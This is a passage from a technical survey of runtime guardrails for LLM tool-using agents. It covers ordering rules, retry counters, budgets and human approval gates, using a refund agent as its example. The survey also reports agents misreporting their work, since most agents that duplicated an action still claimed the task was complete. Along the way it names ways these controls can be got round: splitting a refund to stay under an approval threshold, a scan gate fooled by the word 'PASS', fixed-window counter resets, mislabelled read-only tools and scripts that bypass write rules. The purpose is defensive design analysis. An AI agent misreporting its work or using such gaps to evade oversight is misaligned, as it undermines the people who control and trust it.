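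Agent-C tests all the rules together, so it can detect conflicts early. The shop in the earlier example requires a confirmation after every refund but forbids messages once an account is closed. If the agent proposes `close_account` while a confirmation is still unsent, no continuation can satisfy both rules, so Agent-C blocks the call. ContrAgent may not detect the conflict until the session ends.

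Z3 may also fail to decide a hard formula. Agent-C discards a call unless Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, so such a failure can block a compliant call but doesn't cause a violation.

### Why rules may not refer to future outputs

An Agent-C rule can use the result of an earlier call, but not the result of the proposed call or any later one, because those results don't exist yet and Z3 would have to assume values for them. If a rule required every refund to return "refunded", Z3 could assume that result before the call ran, and Agent-C would allow the call. If the payment service then failed, the trace would break the rule, and no later call could repair it. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally has kept all its rules, but the proof holds only if a tool's result cannot turn a compliant trace into a violation.

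Negating a rule about the past can turn it into a rule about the future, so Agent-C also rejects negated `before` and `seq` rules that mention results or tool state.

An `after` rule, which obliges the agent to follow one call with another, can refer to the arguments of the two calls but not their results. Suppose a rule requires the agent to call `send_confirmation` after issuing a refund. The agent satisfies the rule by making the call, even if the email bounces. If the refund itself fails, the agent must still call `send_confirmation`.

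Agent-C rules can, however, read current facts from the tools' own data. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a refund paid to her PayPal account although she bought the goods by credit card. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account. The trace may not show how she paid, so the rule calls a read-only function that the tool's developer has supplied:

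```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation of the policy, but the rule's second half accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". It would therefore accept a stranger's gift card unless the refund tool rejects cards from other accounts. The check is also reliable only if no other process changes the data before the refund. A busy shop would need the payment service to repeat the check when it issues the refund.

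### Privileges, trace patterns and probabilities

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) write policies as lists of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool with certain arguments. In their example, an assistant may call `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

Such a rule can't refer to an earlier call, but the policy can change during the session. A refund agent could start without permission to use `issue_refund`. After the policy check for order 812 succeeds, a language model would propose a new policy that allows the refund of that order. Since an attacker might fool this model, Progent uses a solver to compare the new policy with the old one. It requires approval if the update adds any permissions and otherwise applies it automatically.

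Allowing a refund adds a permission, so the shop would have to approve every refund or configure Progent to approve additions automatically. With automatic approval, the order of the calls would depend on the language model that proposes the updates, and the solver would no longer protect it. Progent is much better suited to limiting an agent to the tools a task needs than to controlling the order in which it calls them.

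Cedar, Amazon's authorisation language, comes from ordinary online services. Rules in this style determine who may perform which action on which resource. Palumbo and colleagues describe these decisions as depending on identity, group membership and the resource's attributes. A developer could store "policy checked" as an attribute of the order and write a rule that requires it, but other code would have to set the attribute at the right moment and clear it again.

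Invariant Guardrails matches patterns in the trace, such as one call followed by another, so it can express order directly. Xiao and colleagues object that it has no formal semantics and no check for conflicting rules. Without formal semantics, a developer has to test a pattern to learn how it handles edge cases, such as the agent making the first call twice.

Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework by Bhardwaj, enforces contracts under a probabilistic satisfaction relation, according to Xiao and colleagues. Such a contract might require that 99% of sessions check the policy first. This suits a model whose behaviour varies between runs, and a shop could use it to compare two models. But a monitor can't use it to decide how to handle a particular refund, because one bad session is compatible with the contract.

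The table compares the languages that have the clearest published definitions, and includes ContrAgent.

| Language | Order | Data matching | Counts | Obligations | Tool state | Conflict checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | in a Python predicate | in Python | in Python | a rule triggered by the end of the task | only through custom Python | none in the language |
| Agent-C | `before`, `seq` | compares arguments and earlier results | not among its five predicates | `after`, tested again at the end | read-only functions | contradictory rules block every call |
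| FORGE | facts about earlier events | shared variables | sums over events | only as a condition on a later call | facts and outside functions | offline analysis; a denial wins at run time |
| Progent | only by changing the policy | fixed values and patterns | none | none | none | overlap analysis; compares old and new policies |
| ContrAgent | temporal operators | values saved during the session | counters | yes, tested again at the end | only what the session has recorded | tests whether all contracts can hold together |

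*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Progent's type checker and a tool that looks for overlapping conditions in its policies, but still describes writing those policies by hand as error-prone.

Most published comparisons come from people who built one of the systems. Palumbo and colleagues score seven systems on five features, and only FORGE has all five. Xiao and colleagues, who built ContrAgent, object that a FORGE policy can require a past condition but not a follow-up action.

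That objection is correct, but there is a partial workaround. Palumbo and colleagues wanted a coding agent to run a security scan after every edit, which is an obligation. They wrote it as a condition on publishing the code, so FORGE denies the push if any edit has not been followed by a successful scan. An agent that never publishes can leave its edits unscanned, but that does little harm in this case. A similar rule could stop a refund agent from issuing another refund until it has confirmed the last one, but the final refund of the session could still go unconfirmed.

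FORGE's coding rules also use Datalog to count. They add up the sizes of all unscanned edits and, once the total exceeds 1,000 lines, deny further edits until a scan succeeds. Any edit made after a scan needs a new scan. In Agent-C, no predicate can directly require a new policy check between one refund and the next, because each predicate relates only two calls and can't exclude a third between them.

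### Rules that contradict each other

A large set of rules will eventually contain two that conflict. If one rule permits a tool call and another denies it, FORGE denies the call, which is safe but may block legitimate work. Developers can also check a Datalog policy for contradictions and redundant rules before they deploy it, although these checks can be incomplete if the policy is fully recursive.

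ContrAgent checks whether all its contracts can apply and be satisfied together. If they can't, it finds the smallest sets of contracts that conflict. It ignores sets whose assumptions about the environment contradict each other, because those contracts never apply at the same time. It also handles simple arithmetic, so it detects that "at most five calls" and "more than seven calls" are incompatible.

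This test can miss a serious conflict. Suppose one contract makes `send_confirmation` the required next call after every refund, and another makes `log_refund` the required next call. Both hold in a session without refunds, so the contracts are jointly satisfiable and the test reports no conflict. But after the first refund, the agent cannot satisfy both. An author can expose the conflict by requiring at least one refund and rerunning the test.

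### Responses to a violation

AgentSpec makes the response part of each rule and offers four:

- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed or end the task.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the model of the violation and has it plan a corrective action.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the author of the rule has specified.
- `stop` ends the task.

Using `stop` on an early refund would be harsh, because the customer would lose her refund over the agent's mistake. AgentSpec has no response that only rejects one call and gives a reason, but `llm_self_examine` comes close. The rules must also apply to the corrective action it produces, or the model could propose the same refund again. Wang and colleagues describe continuous re-evaluation after each action, but their formal definition of `llm_self_examine` adds the corrective action to the trajectory without checking it against the rules.

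When a call breaks a contract in ContrAgent, the monitor blocks it by default, but each contract can instead have the monitor redirect the call to a safer alternative or escalate it to a person. Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. FORGE returns a denial with an explanation, and it can also modify permitted web requests, for instance by adding a credential on the server.

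The right response depends on what went wrong. If the agent has skipped a step, an explanation will often be enough. If it hasn't received the information it needs, more thinking won't help. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The rule allows transfers to verified family members and refers all others to the user, since Bob might be a new employee rather than the user's son.

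A rule can't always work by refusing an action. A self-driving car with another vehicle less than 10 metres ahead is already in that position, so the AgentSpec rule for this case changes the car's settings, such as the distances it keeps when following and overtaking.

### Edit automata

Schneider's monitors can only halt a program or let it continue. An edit automaton is a monitor that can also suppress a proposed action while the program continues, or insert actions of its own. Blocking a call is suppression, `invoke_action` can serve as insertion, and redirecting a call combines the two. Asking a person or the model is harder to classify, because the monitor suppresses the call for the moment and what happens next depends on the answer.

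These extra powers matter most for obligations, which a halting monitor can't enforce. In theory, an edit automaton could hold back each refund until the agent proposes the matching confirmation, then release both, so that no session contains an unconfirmed refund. In practice, an LLM agent would usually get stuck, because it needs the result of the refund before it can confirm anything.

Inserting the missing call is more practical. An AgentSpec rule triggered by the end of the task could check for an unconfirmed refund and send the confirmation itself. Unlike ContrAgent's reminder, this doesn't depend on the model making the call. But someone has to specify the arguments of the inserted call, and the email service can still fail. Such failures don't arise for the abstract automaton only because every action it emits is treated as having taken place.

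Substitution can also mislead the model. If the monitor replaces a refund with a request for a manager to consider one, and returns only "success", the model will probably tell the customer that her money is on the way. The framework should return the name and result of the call that actually ran, and record that call in the trace.

### What a refusal message needs

A message that reads only "permission denied" leaves the model guessing. It may repeat the call, or tell the customer that the payment system is down. ContrAgent's messages identify the contract, explain the violation briefly and, where possible, give a replacement or the required next action. For the early refund, a useful message would be:

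`issue_refund(order=812) did not run. This order has no successful policy check. Call check_policy(order=812), then try again.`

The model receives confirmation that no money has moved, along with the unmet condition and the tool that can satisfy it. Without the order number, an agent handling two orders could check the wrong one.

Palumbo and colleagues show how a coding agent responds to such a message. The agent adds a search function to a small web service and tries to publish it. FORGE blocks the push and returns a message stating that the edits need a security scan and suggesting the scanning tool. The agent runs the scan, which finds that an attacker could inject database commands through the new function. The agent rewrites the code, passes the scan and publishes.

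When no further step can make a call acceptable, the refusal message should make that clear. After an agent has read both an untrusted document and sensitive data, FORGE's refusal message includes an instruction not to email external addresses. If the message suggested rewording the email instead, the agent might spend the rest of the session trying new versions.

What the model sees on its next attempt also matters. In another demonstration by Palumbo and colleagues, a manager's assistant asks a personal assistant when Alex is free. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents, so FORGE blocks it with an instruction to give only the times. For the second attempt, the model receives its rejected reply and the reason for the refusal, but not the private notes behind the reply, so it can remove details but can't look up new ones. Here a language model decides whether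 a reply gives away private reasons, so the rule is not strictly a runtime contract. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss a cleverly worded disclosure.

A helpful message also shows a misled agent how to satisfy the rule. This is safe as long as the agent can't fake the missing fact. FORGE therefore looks for "PASS" in the scanner's own output and ignores any claim by the agent that the scan succeeded. But the published rule accepts any scan result that contains the word, so a failing report that quoted a line of code with "PASS" in it would open the gate.

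### When the agent finds no permitted call

Agent-C gives the model a limited number of attempts to produce a compliant call. If they all fail, Agent-C inserts a call to a tool named `emit_error`, which records the possible reasons for the failure and changes nothing outside the conversation. The model reads this error at its next step and can try something else, ask the customer a question or explain that it can't help.

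A compliant call may still exist when the attempts run out. Agent-C's test ensures that the rules leave some way to continue, in theory, from every trace it allows, but the model may not find it. The continuation that Z3 finds may also be useless in practice. For example, it might include a policy check that grants permission when the real policy forbids the refund.

Other designs can allow a call after which the agent can't avoid breaking a contract. In the example with `send_confirmation` and `log_refund`, both contracts can be satisfied until the refund goes through. After that, any call the agent proposes breaks one of them, and so does ending the session. Better refusal messages can't help, because there is no correct next step to suggest. A monitor would have refused the refund if it had checked whether both contracts could still be satisfied afterward, with only one call per step.

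Developers therefore need to keep a way out of every state. The simplest is a tool that hands the conversation to a person, which no ordering rule should block. FORGE's retail rules let the agent transfer a customer to a human even before the customer has logged in. In the PayPal case, Agent-C blocked the refund to the wrong account, and the agent transferred the customer to a human.

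## How are retry limits specified and counted?

The shop's second rule allows at most two refund attempts. A program could almost enforce this with a single integer that counts attempts, but someone has to decide which calls increase the count and when it resets to zero. The program must also be able to detect every attempt.

### What to count, and over what period

Suppose a customer wants refunds for two orders while the payment service is failing:

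| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `check_policy(order=812)` | refund allowed, up to $60 |
| 2 | `issue_refund(order=812, amount=60)` | error: payment service unavailable |
| 3 | `issue_refund(order=812, amount=60)` | error: payment service unavailable |
| 4 | `check_policy(order=813)` | refund allowed, up to $25 |
| 5 | `issue_refund(order=813, amount=25)` | proposed |

Whether step 5 may run depends on what "at most two" counts:

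- **All calls to the tool.** The count is already two, so the monitor blocks step 5, although the agent has never tried to refund order 813.
- **Consecutive calls.** The policy check at step 4 ended the run of refund calls, so step 5 is allowed. But the agent could also retry order 812 forever by checking the policy between attempts.
- **Failed calls.** Two refunds have failed, so the monitor blocks step 5. Had they succeeded, this limit would never stop the agent from issuing more.
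- **Identical calls.** Step 5 has new arguments, so it is allowed. So is a third attempt at order 812 for $59.99.

The shop probably wants to allow two attempts per order, which requires a separate counter for each order number. ContrAgent has no built-in counter for this. Xiao and colleagues list counters for all calls to a tool, the current run of consecutive calls, and tokens used, but none for failed or identical calls.

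Counts of repeated calls are more useful for noticing that an agent is stuck. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data, with a detector that responds to repeated calls by making the model summarise its work. The detector fired 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent carried on until it reached an overall cap on calls. TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft, looks for a repeated action with a repeated result. An agent that repeats a call and gets new information each time doesn't trigger it, but one that keeps checking whether a slow job has finished still could.

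Every counter also needs a scope and a rule for when it resets. A limit of two refunds per session starts again when the customer opens a new chat, so the count for a daily limit per customer has to be stored in a database outside the session. Fixed time windows have a similar loophole. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives an example rule that caps shell commands at ten per minute. If the counter resets at the start of each minute, an agent can run ten commands at 12:00:59 and ten more a second later. A rolling window prevents this, but the monitor then has to store the time of each recent call.

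A limit can also have the wrong scope when several agents share a task. Microsoft ran a research agent and a summarising agent as separate programs with a shared $2 limit. Each program kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every local check passed. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy that lags slightly behind the ledger, so agents running at the same time could still exceed the limit. The strict alternative requires a network request before every call.

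### Running the counter over a trace

In ContrAgent's notation, the session-wide version of the shop's rule is `G(Cnt(refund) ≤ 2)`, where `Cnt(refund)` is the number of refund calls so far. The monitor provisionally adds the proposed call to the count, tests the predicate, and then allows or blocks the call. Here the agent keeps trying to refund order 812:

| Proposed call | Count if allowed | Decision | Count afterwards |
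|---|---|---|---|
| `check_policy` | 0 | allow | 0 |
| `issue_refund` | 1 | allow; the service fails | 1 |
| `issue_refund` | 2 | allow; the service fails | 2 |
| `issue_refund` | 3 | block | 2 |
| `issue_refund` | 3 | block | 2 |

The last two rows are the same because ContrAgent removes a rejected call from the monitored trace. Xiao and colleagues don't say that the counter also returns to its earlier value, but it must. If it stayed at three, the predicate would be false at every later step, and the monitor would block even a call that transfers the customer to a person.

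The agent can therefore keep proposing the third refund forever. No money moves, but each proposal uses a model call, and the customer is still waiting. The fix is a second counter that counts refusals and that the rollback doesn't change. After three refusals of the same call, for example, the framework could end the session or escalate. Agent-C's limit on attempts only partly solves the problem, because it applies to a single step, and the model can propose the same call again at the next step.

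The monitor should also count each call as soon as it allows the call, without waiting for the result. A model can request three refunds in one reply. If the framework runs them in parallel and the counter changes only when results arrive, the monitor allows all three while the counter is still at zero. For a limit on failures, the monitor can count each unfinished call as a failure until its result arrives.

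### Three layers of retries

The monitor counts the calls the model proposes, but other software may repeat each request after that. Suppose the payment library makes up to three attempts per request, the framework runs a failing tool up to three times per call, and the model proposes the call three times. The payment service can then receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The shop's limit of two reduces this only to 18. A setting of "three retries" often means one attempt plus three more, so three layers with that setting allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

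The simplest remedy is to let one layer retry and limit the others to a single attempt. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave agents tasks on simulated services that sometimes failed, and graded whether each required action happened exactly once. Adding a wrapper that silently repeated failed requests up to three times cut the success rate from 72% to 50%. Many of those requests had already worked, and only the reply had been lost.

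Li's wrapper used exponential backoff, in which the wait doubles after each failure, say from one second to two and then four. Programmers usually add random variation, called jitter, so that many clients don't all retry at the same moment. Backoff gives an overloaded service time to recover, but it doesn't show whether an earlier request took effect.

A circuit breaker protects the service from the combined calls of all its callers. It counts recent failures and, once they pass a threshold, refuses further calls immediately. After a pause it lets a trial call through, and if that succeeds it allows normal calls again. In the refund example, a breaker would stop each new session from using its two attempts on a payment service that is down. Microsoft uses the term for a stricter mechanism in which TokenOps, after halting a run, refuses every later call in that run until a human operator resumes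 the run.

### When a timed-out refund may have gone through

A limit of two attempts still lets the agent refund the customer twice. If `issue_refund` times out, the request may have been lost, the refund may have gone through without a reply, or the request may still be on its way.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry in either of two situations. In the first, there is proof that the original attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds no refund is not enough, since the refund may appear a minute after the lookup. In the second, the request has a valid idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches. When a service that supports such keys receives the same key again, it returns the original outcome instead of repeating the action. This protection covers only the same operation with the same data, and only for as long as the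 service stores the key, which is 24 hours in the paper's simulated service.

Checking before retrying can't replace the key in general. Li proves this by comparing a lost request with a slow one. The agent can't tell them apart until the slow request arrives. To be sure of finishing the job when a request is lost, the agent must eventually resend it, so it will also resend a request that is still on its way. If the original then arrives, the customer gets two refunds. Waiting first works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When Li drew delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

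The models in Li's tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and each task included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When only the reply was lost, the frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they first checked whether it had gone through. When the request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56% of episodes. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Making keys available for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The services were simulated and the faults deliberate, so these rates are not estimates of how often real customers get paid twice.

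Leaving the choice of key to the model is risky. Liu and colleagues showed models an unrelated key next to the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the unrelated key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

The framework can generate the key instead. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its data and a time interval. A retry would get a new key and lose its protection if it fell into the next interval, or if it sent an email that the model had reworded. Two intended refunds for the same amount in the same interval could get the same key if nothing else in the data distinguished them. Storing one key for each intended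 action, as Li recommends, avoids the first two problems, provided the framework can recognise a retry.

### Budgets and the call that costs too much

A refund call adds exactly one to a counter, but the tokens or money that a call will use are harder to count in advance. Agent Contracts (Ye and Tan, January 2026) gives each resource a budget *b* and a running consumption *c*. Its examples include 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, ten iterations and $5 of outside costs.

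The contract requires consumption *c* to stay within the budget *b* for every resource (*c* ≤ *b*), but its formal state machine treats *c* ≥ *b* as a violation. An agent that uses exactly its budget therefore violates the contract even though it meets the requirement. With a budget of two refund calls, a literal implementation would end the contract right after the second call, before the agent could send the confirmation.

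Ye and Tan suggest keeping delegated budgets within the original one by holding back 10–15% of it as a reserve and dividing the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or by negotiation. Suppose three agents share 100,000 tokens with 10,000 held in reserve, so each gets 30,000. If the first finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 go back to the reserve, which then holds 22,000 for any agent that runs short.

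Such budgets can't stop a single expensive model call, because the framework can count the call's tokens only after it returns. It can only block the next call. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. They report no violations of the shared budget in that test's 50 runs, but they verified that the allocated budgets added up correctly, which is much easier than keeping actual token use within the budget.

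A worst-case estimate closes much of this gap for model calls. Before each call, Microsoft's TokenOps adds the estimated cost of the input to the cost of the longest permitted output. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, it shortens the permitted output or halts the run. The same approach works for a tool only if its maximum price is known in advance, which may not be the case for a database that charges by the amount of data it searches.

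Ye and Tan ran their main experiment on 70 programming problems with models from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family. One agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90% fewer than the 34,606 they used without one. They solved 37 problems (52.9%) with the contract and 42 (60.0%) without it. That difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

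The token budget probably had little to do with the saving, since it was 50,000 tokens, more than ten times what the average contracted run used. Contracted runs were also limited to three iterations, while the others were allowed six, and their prompts included the remaining budget. Most of the difference seems to come from a few runaway cases, since the standard deviation without a contract was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean. A cap on iterations is a good, simple remedy for such cases.

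Their other two experiments are smaller. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with a quality threshold and an iteration limit used 23% fewer tokens than agents without them. One agent without them kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. The shorter time limit directly hurt performance, since 26% of the attempts under it ran out of time.

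### Step limits in agent frameworks

Popular frameworks already include some limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main settings, citing the frameworks' documentation: `max_iterations` in LangChain, a recursion limit in LangGraph, `max_iter` in CrewAI, and `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which raises an error when the agent exceeds it. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found that all eight offer iteration limits and timeouts, but four only partially support rate limits.

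These settings count rounds of the agent loop, but in different units. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) gives LangGraph's default as 25 "supersteps". If the agent alternates between a model step and a tool step, this allows 12 rounds of tool use, each of which can contain several parallel calls. The same study ran the OpenAI SDK with a limit of 40 turns, in which a refund agent could look up the customer, check the policy and then attempt 38 refunds. In all three set-ups the study compared, the model decides whether to retry a failed tool call, so a developer who wants a limit of two retries has to add it.

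A limit also has to cover the loop that repeats. A cap on one agent's turns does not stop an outer loop from restarting that agent. Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective bound and confirmed 68, including 17 retry loops, in 47 projects. One assistant, published by NVIDIA as an example application, responds to each empty model reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and asking again, with no limit on retries. The share of affected projects, about 0.7%, is probably an underestimate, because the search reported only loops that matched its rules.

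### How much finished work do limits cost?

Sigdel and Baral (March 2026) tested progressively stricter policies in a system that they call Policy-First Tooling. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls on simulated tools, altered 20% of eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid, and added faults such as timeouts and rate limits. Five groups of tasks, five policy packs, three fault profiles (none, mild and harsh) and three random seeds make 225 runs, or 45 per pack. Each pack adds to the one before:

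| Pack | What it adds | Violation prevention | Retry amplification | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | no checks | 0 | 3.774 | 0.356 |
| P1 | argument types | 0 | 3.344 | 0.356 |
| P2 | allowed and forbidden tools | 0 | 3.344 | 0.356 |
| P3 | argument rules, call and cost budgets | 0.597 | 1.689 | 0.133 |
| P4 | approvals and removal of secrets from outputs | 0.681 | 1.378 | 0.067 |

Violation prevention is the share of deliberately inserted unsafe calls that the policy blocked. Retry amplification is the number of calls executed divided by the minimum needed, so a task that needs six calls but takes nine scores 1.5. Task success requires finishing within budget and without a policy violation. If each run either passed or failed, the success figures correspond to 16 of 45 runs succeeding without checks, 6 under P3 and 3 under P4.

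The strictest pack loses four-fifths of the successful runs, but the experiment used recorded sequences of calls, not a language model. A recorded sequence can't change after a refusal, so the experiment omits the recovery that refusal messages are supposed to make possible. A live agent might finish more of these tasks, or it might use up its budget proposing the same forbidden call. Even with no policy, nearly two-thirds of the benchmark's runs fail.

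The fall in retry amplification may overstate the improvement, because a run that stops early executes fewer calls, which lowers the ratio just as avoiding pointless retries does. Sigdel and Baral attribute the shorter delays under strict packs partly to earlier denials. The replay does show which inserted calls each pack catches, because it used the same tasks and seeded faults for every pack. The improvement is statistically clear from P2 to P3 but not from P3 to P4. However, P3 introduces argument rules and budgets together, so the results can't show how much the retry limit alone contributed.

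## When should an action wait for a person, and how does the pause work?

The shop's third rule holds any refund above $100 until a person approves it. Holding the call is easy because the monitor already sits between the model and the payment service. The harder parts are choosing which calls to hold, keeping the run intact while it waits overnight, verifying that an approval is genuine, and getting the person to read the request before answering.

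### Which calls to hold

The $100 threshold tests only the size of a refund. Reversibility, environment and recipient matter as well:

| Property | The agent may proceed | The agent should wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | adding a note to the order | paying out money |
| Size | $60 | $150 |
| Environment | the payment service's test mode | the live service |
| Recipient | the card that paid for the order | an account the customer has just supplied |

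Whether an action should wait for approval usually depends first on whether it can be undone, since reversible mistakes need less of a person's attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows this principle in its automatic approval mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the actions that run without any check include reading and searching files. They also include editing files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits in version control. More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside, switching off logging and deploying to production.

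The same command can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted work, which does no harm if there is none. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may leak it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the mode now checks the repository's status and the destination of a push before it decides. Anthropic points out that an agent may honestly mistake a shared resource for a test copy, so the mode shouldn't rely on the agent's own view of the environment.

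An agent that can't refund $150 without approval could avoid the threshold by issuing two refunds of $75. The shop's retry limit allows two attempts, so both refunds would pass all three rules. The threshold should therefore apply to the total refunded per order, which the monitor can track the same way it tracks retries.

A gate can also do more than approve or reject a call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand the call to a person, who can change the arguments or add missing information before it runs.

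### Labels and shell commands

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets the server that provides a tool label it as read-only or destructive. The label is weak evidence of what the tool does, because whoever runs the server writes it and nothing forces the code to match. A careless developer can mislabel a tool, and a malicious one can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. The label also applies to the whole tool rather than to each call, so a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund get the same label.

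An approval gate can safely follow a tool label that makes approval stricter, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. Labels that would loosen approval should get much less trust. The Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the same software as Claude Code, roughly follows this principle. An MCP server can mark a tool as requiring user interaction, and calls to that tool then go to a person even if the developer has a rule that allows them. A read-only label has less effect. When Claude is only planning, a call to a tool with that label still goes to a classifier or to the application for approval unless a rule allows it.

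A single label on a shell can't separate safe calls from dangerous ones, because a shell runs any command typed into it. `ls` lists files and `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's home folder, but both are calls to the same tool. The gate must therefore check the arguments, though these can be uninformative too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Anthropic's classifier is meant to assess what a command will do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It also treats chained commands as one action.

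Fixed rules can miss actions that should wait for a person. If a developer forbids writes to a folder, Claude Code blocks its own file tools and the shell commands it recognises from writing there, but a script that opens the file itself can still write to it. Allow rules are often too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. It puts the share who allow any command at 5%, and the share who allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, at another 43%. Automatic mode ignores these broad rules.

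The refund agent avoids this problem because `issue_refund` does one thing and takes an order and an amount. If a developer can replace a shell with a few narrow tools like this one, the approval rule becomes a simple check on their arguments.

### Pausing and resuming

Suppose the agent proposes `issue_refund(order=815, amount=150)` at five in the afternoon, and the manager will be back at nine the next morning.

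1. The framework intercepts the call and evaluates the approval rule before the tool runs.
2. It saves the conversation, the pending call, the trace and the counters to a database, so that the program can shut down.
3. It shows the manager the tool and its exact arguments, preferably with a sentence about the effect.
4. It records the decision, together with who made it and when.
5. It loads the saved state and continues the same run. If the manager said no, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call.
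6. If the manager said yes, it runs the refund once, even if something causes the run to resume twice.

The documentation of three popular frameworks, as of November 2026, describes how the pause works. LangChain's pause runs on LangGraph, its lower-level library, where a developer arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes.

| | LangChain | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
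| What starts the pause | the tool's name, with an optional `when` test on the call | `needsApproval`, either always or as a function of the arguments | no earlier rule or setting has decided the call, so it reaches the `canUseTool` function |
| Where the run waits | in a saved checkpoint, found by a thread ID | in a `RunState` object, which the application can save as text | in the waiting function, or in a saved session if a hook returns `defer` |
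| Possible answers | approve, edit, reject, or respond in the tool's place | approve or reject, for one call or for the rest of the run | allow, allow with changes, allow and remember, or deny with a reason |
| Time limit | waits indefinitely | up to the application | can wait indefinitely |

All three can pause the $150 refund overnight, but each has some behaviour that could surprise a developer.

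LangChain explains that when a paused LangGraph run resumes, the whole node starts again from the beginning, so anything the node did before the pause happens a second time. A node that emails the customer and then pauses to ask the manager will email the customer twice. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node, and rereading prices, stock or policies after a long wait because they may have changed.

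The `when` test also runs again when the agent resumes. Suppose it compares the refund with a threshold in the shop's settings. The manager rejects the $150 refund, but overnight a colleague has raised the threshold to $200. The call no longer needs approval, so the framework ignores the rejection and the refund goes through. LangChain warns about this behaviour and requires the test to return the same result for the same call. The test should therefore use the threshold that was in force when the agent proposed the call.

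LangChain's fourth answer, "respond", lets a person stand in for the tool, for example by answering a question. The model treats the person's reply as a successful tool result. If a manager tries to reject a refund but mistakenly enters "No, this is too much" as a "respond" message, the model will treat those words as output from a refund tool that ran successfully. LangChain marks messages that come from a reviewer so that an application's screen can distinguish them from real tool output.

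In the OpenAI SDK, several approval requests can be pending at once, and the application may answer some and leave the rest. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* notes that during a long wait, the developer may update the agent while old requests are still pending. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run and resuming it with the matching code. The saved state also contains the application's own data, so any password in that data is saved too.

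In the Claude Agent SDK, a call reaches the approval function only if no earlier step has settled it. Anthropic lists six steps: hooks (the developer's own checks), rules that deny, rules that ask, the permission mode, rules that allow, and finally `canUseTool`. If a developer writes the $100 test in `canUseTool` but also lists `issue_refund` among the allowed tools, the test never runs and the agent can refund any amount. The TypeScript version prints a warning for some mistakes of this kind. A hook that runs before each tool call is a safer place for the test, because it also runs on calls that a later rule would allow. For long waits, the `defer` answer lets the program exit and resume the saved session later.

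### Running the approved call once

A tool call can run more than once even when it was correctly approved. In LangChain's mode that pauses once per call, an application can send several answers together. If one answer is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear as pending, and answering those requests again runs the tools a second time.

A simulation from 2026 shows how this adds up. Its author put 10,000 invented outbound actions through four designs, assuming that the policy had changed in 9% of cases, that approval was missing in 21%, and that each workflow resumed between one and three times:

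| Design | Unapproved | Against current policy | Duplicates | Total sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 2,544 | 1,106 | 2,114 | 12,114 |
| Approval alone | 0 | 879 | 1,673 | 9,570 |
| Approval and a fresh policy check | 0 | 0 | 1,514 | 8,691 |
| The same, plus a durable record of each send | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,177 |

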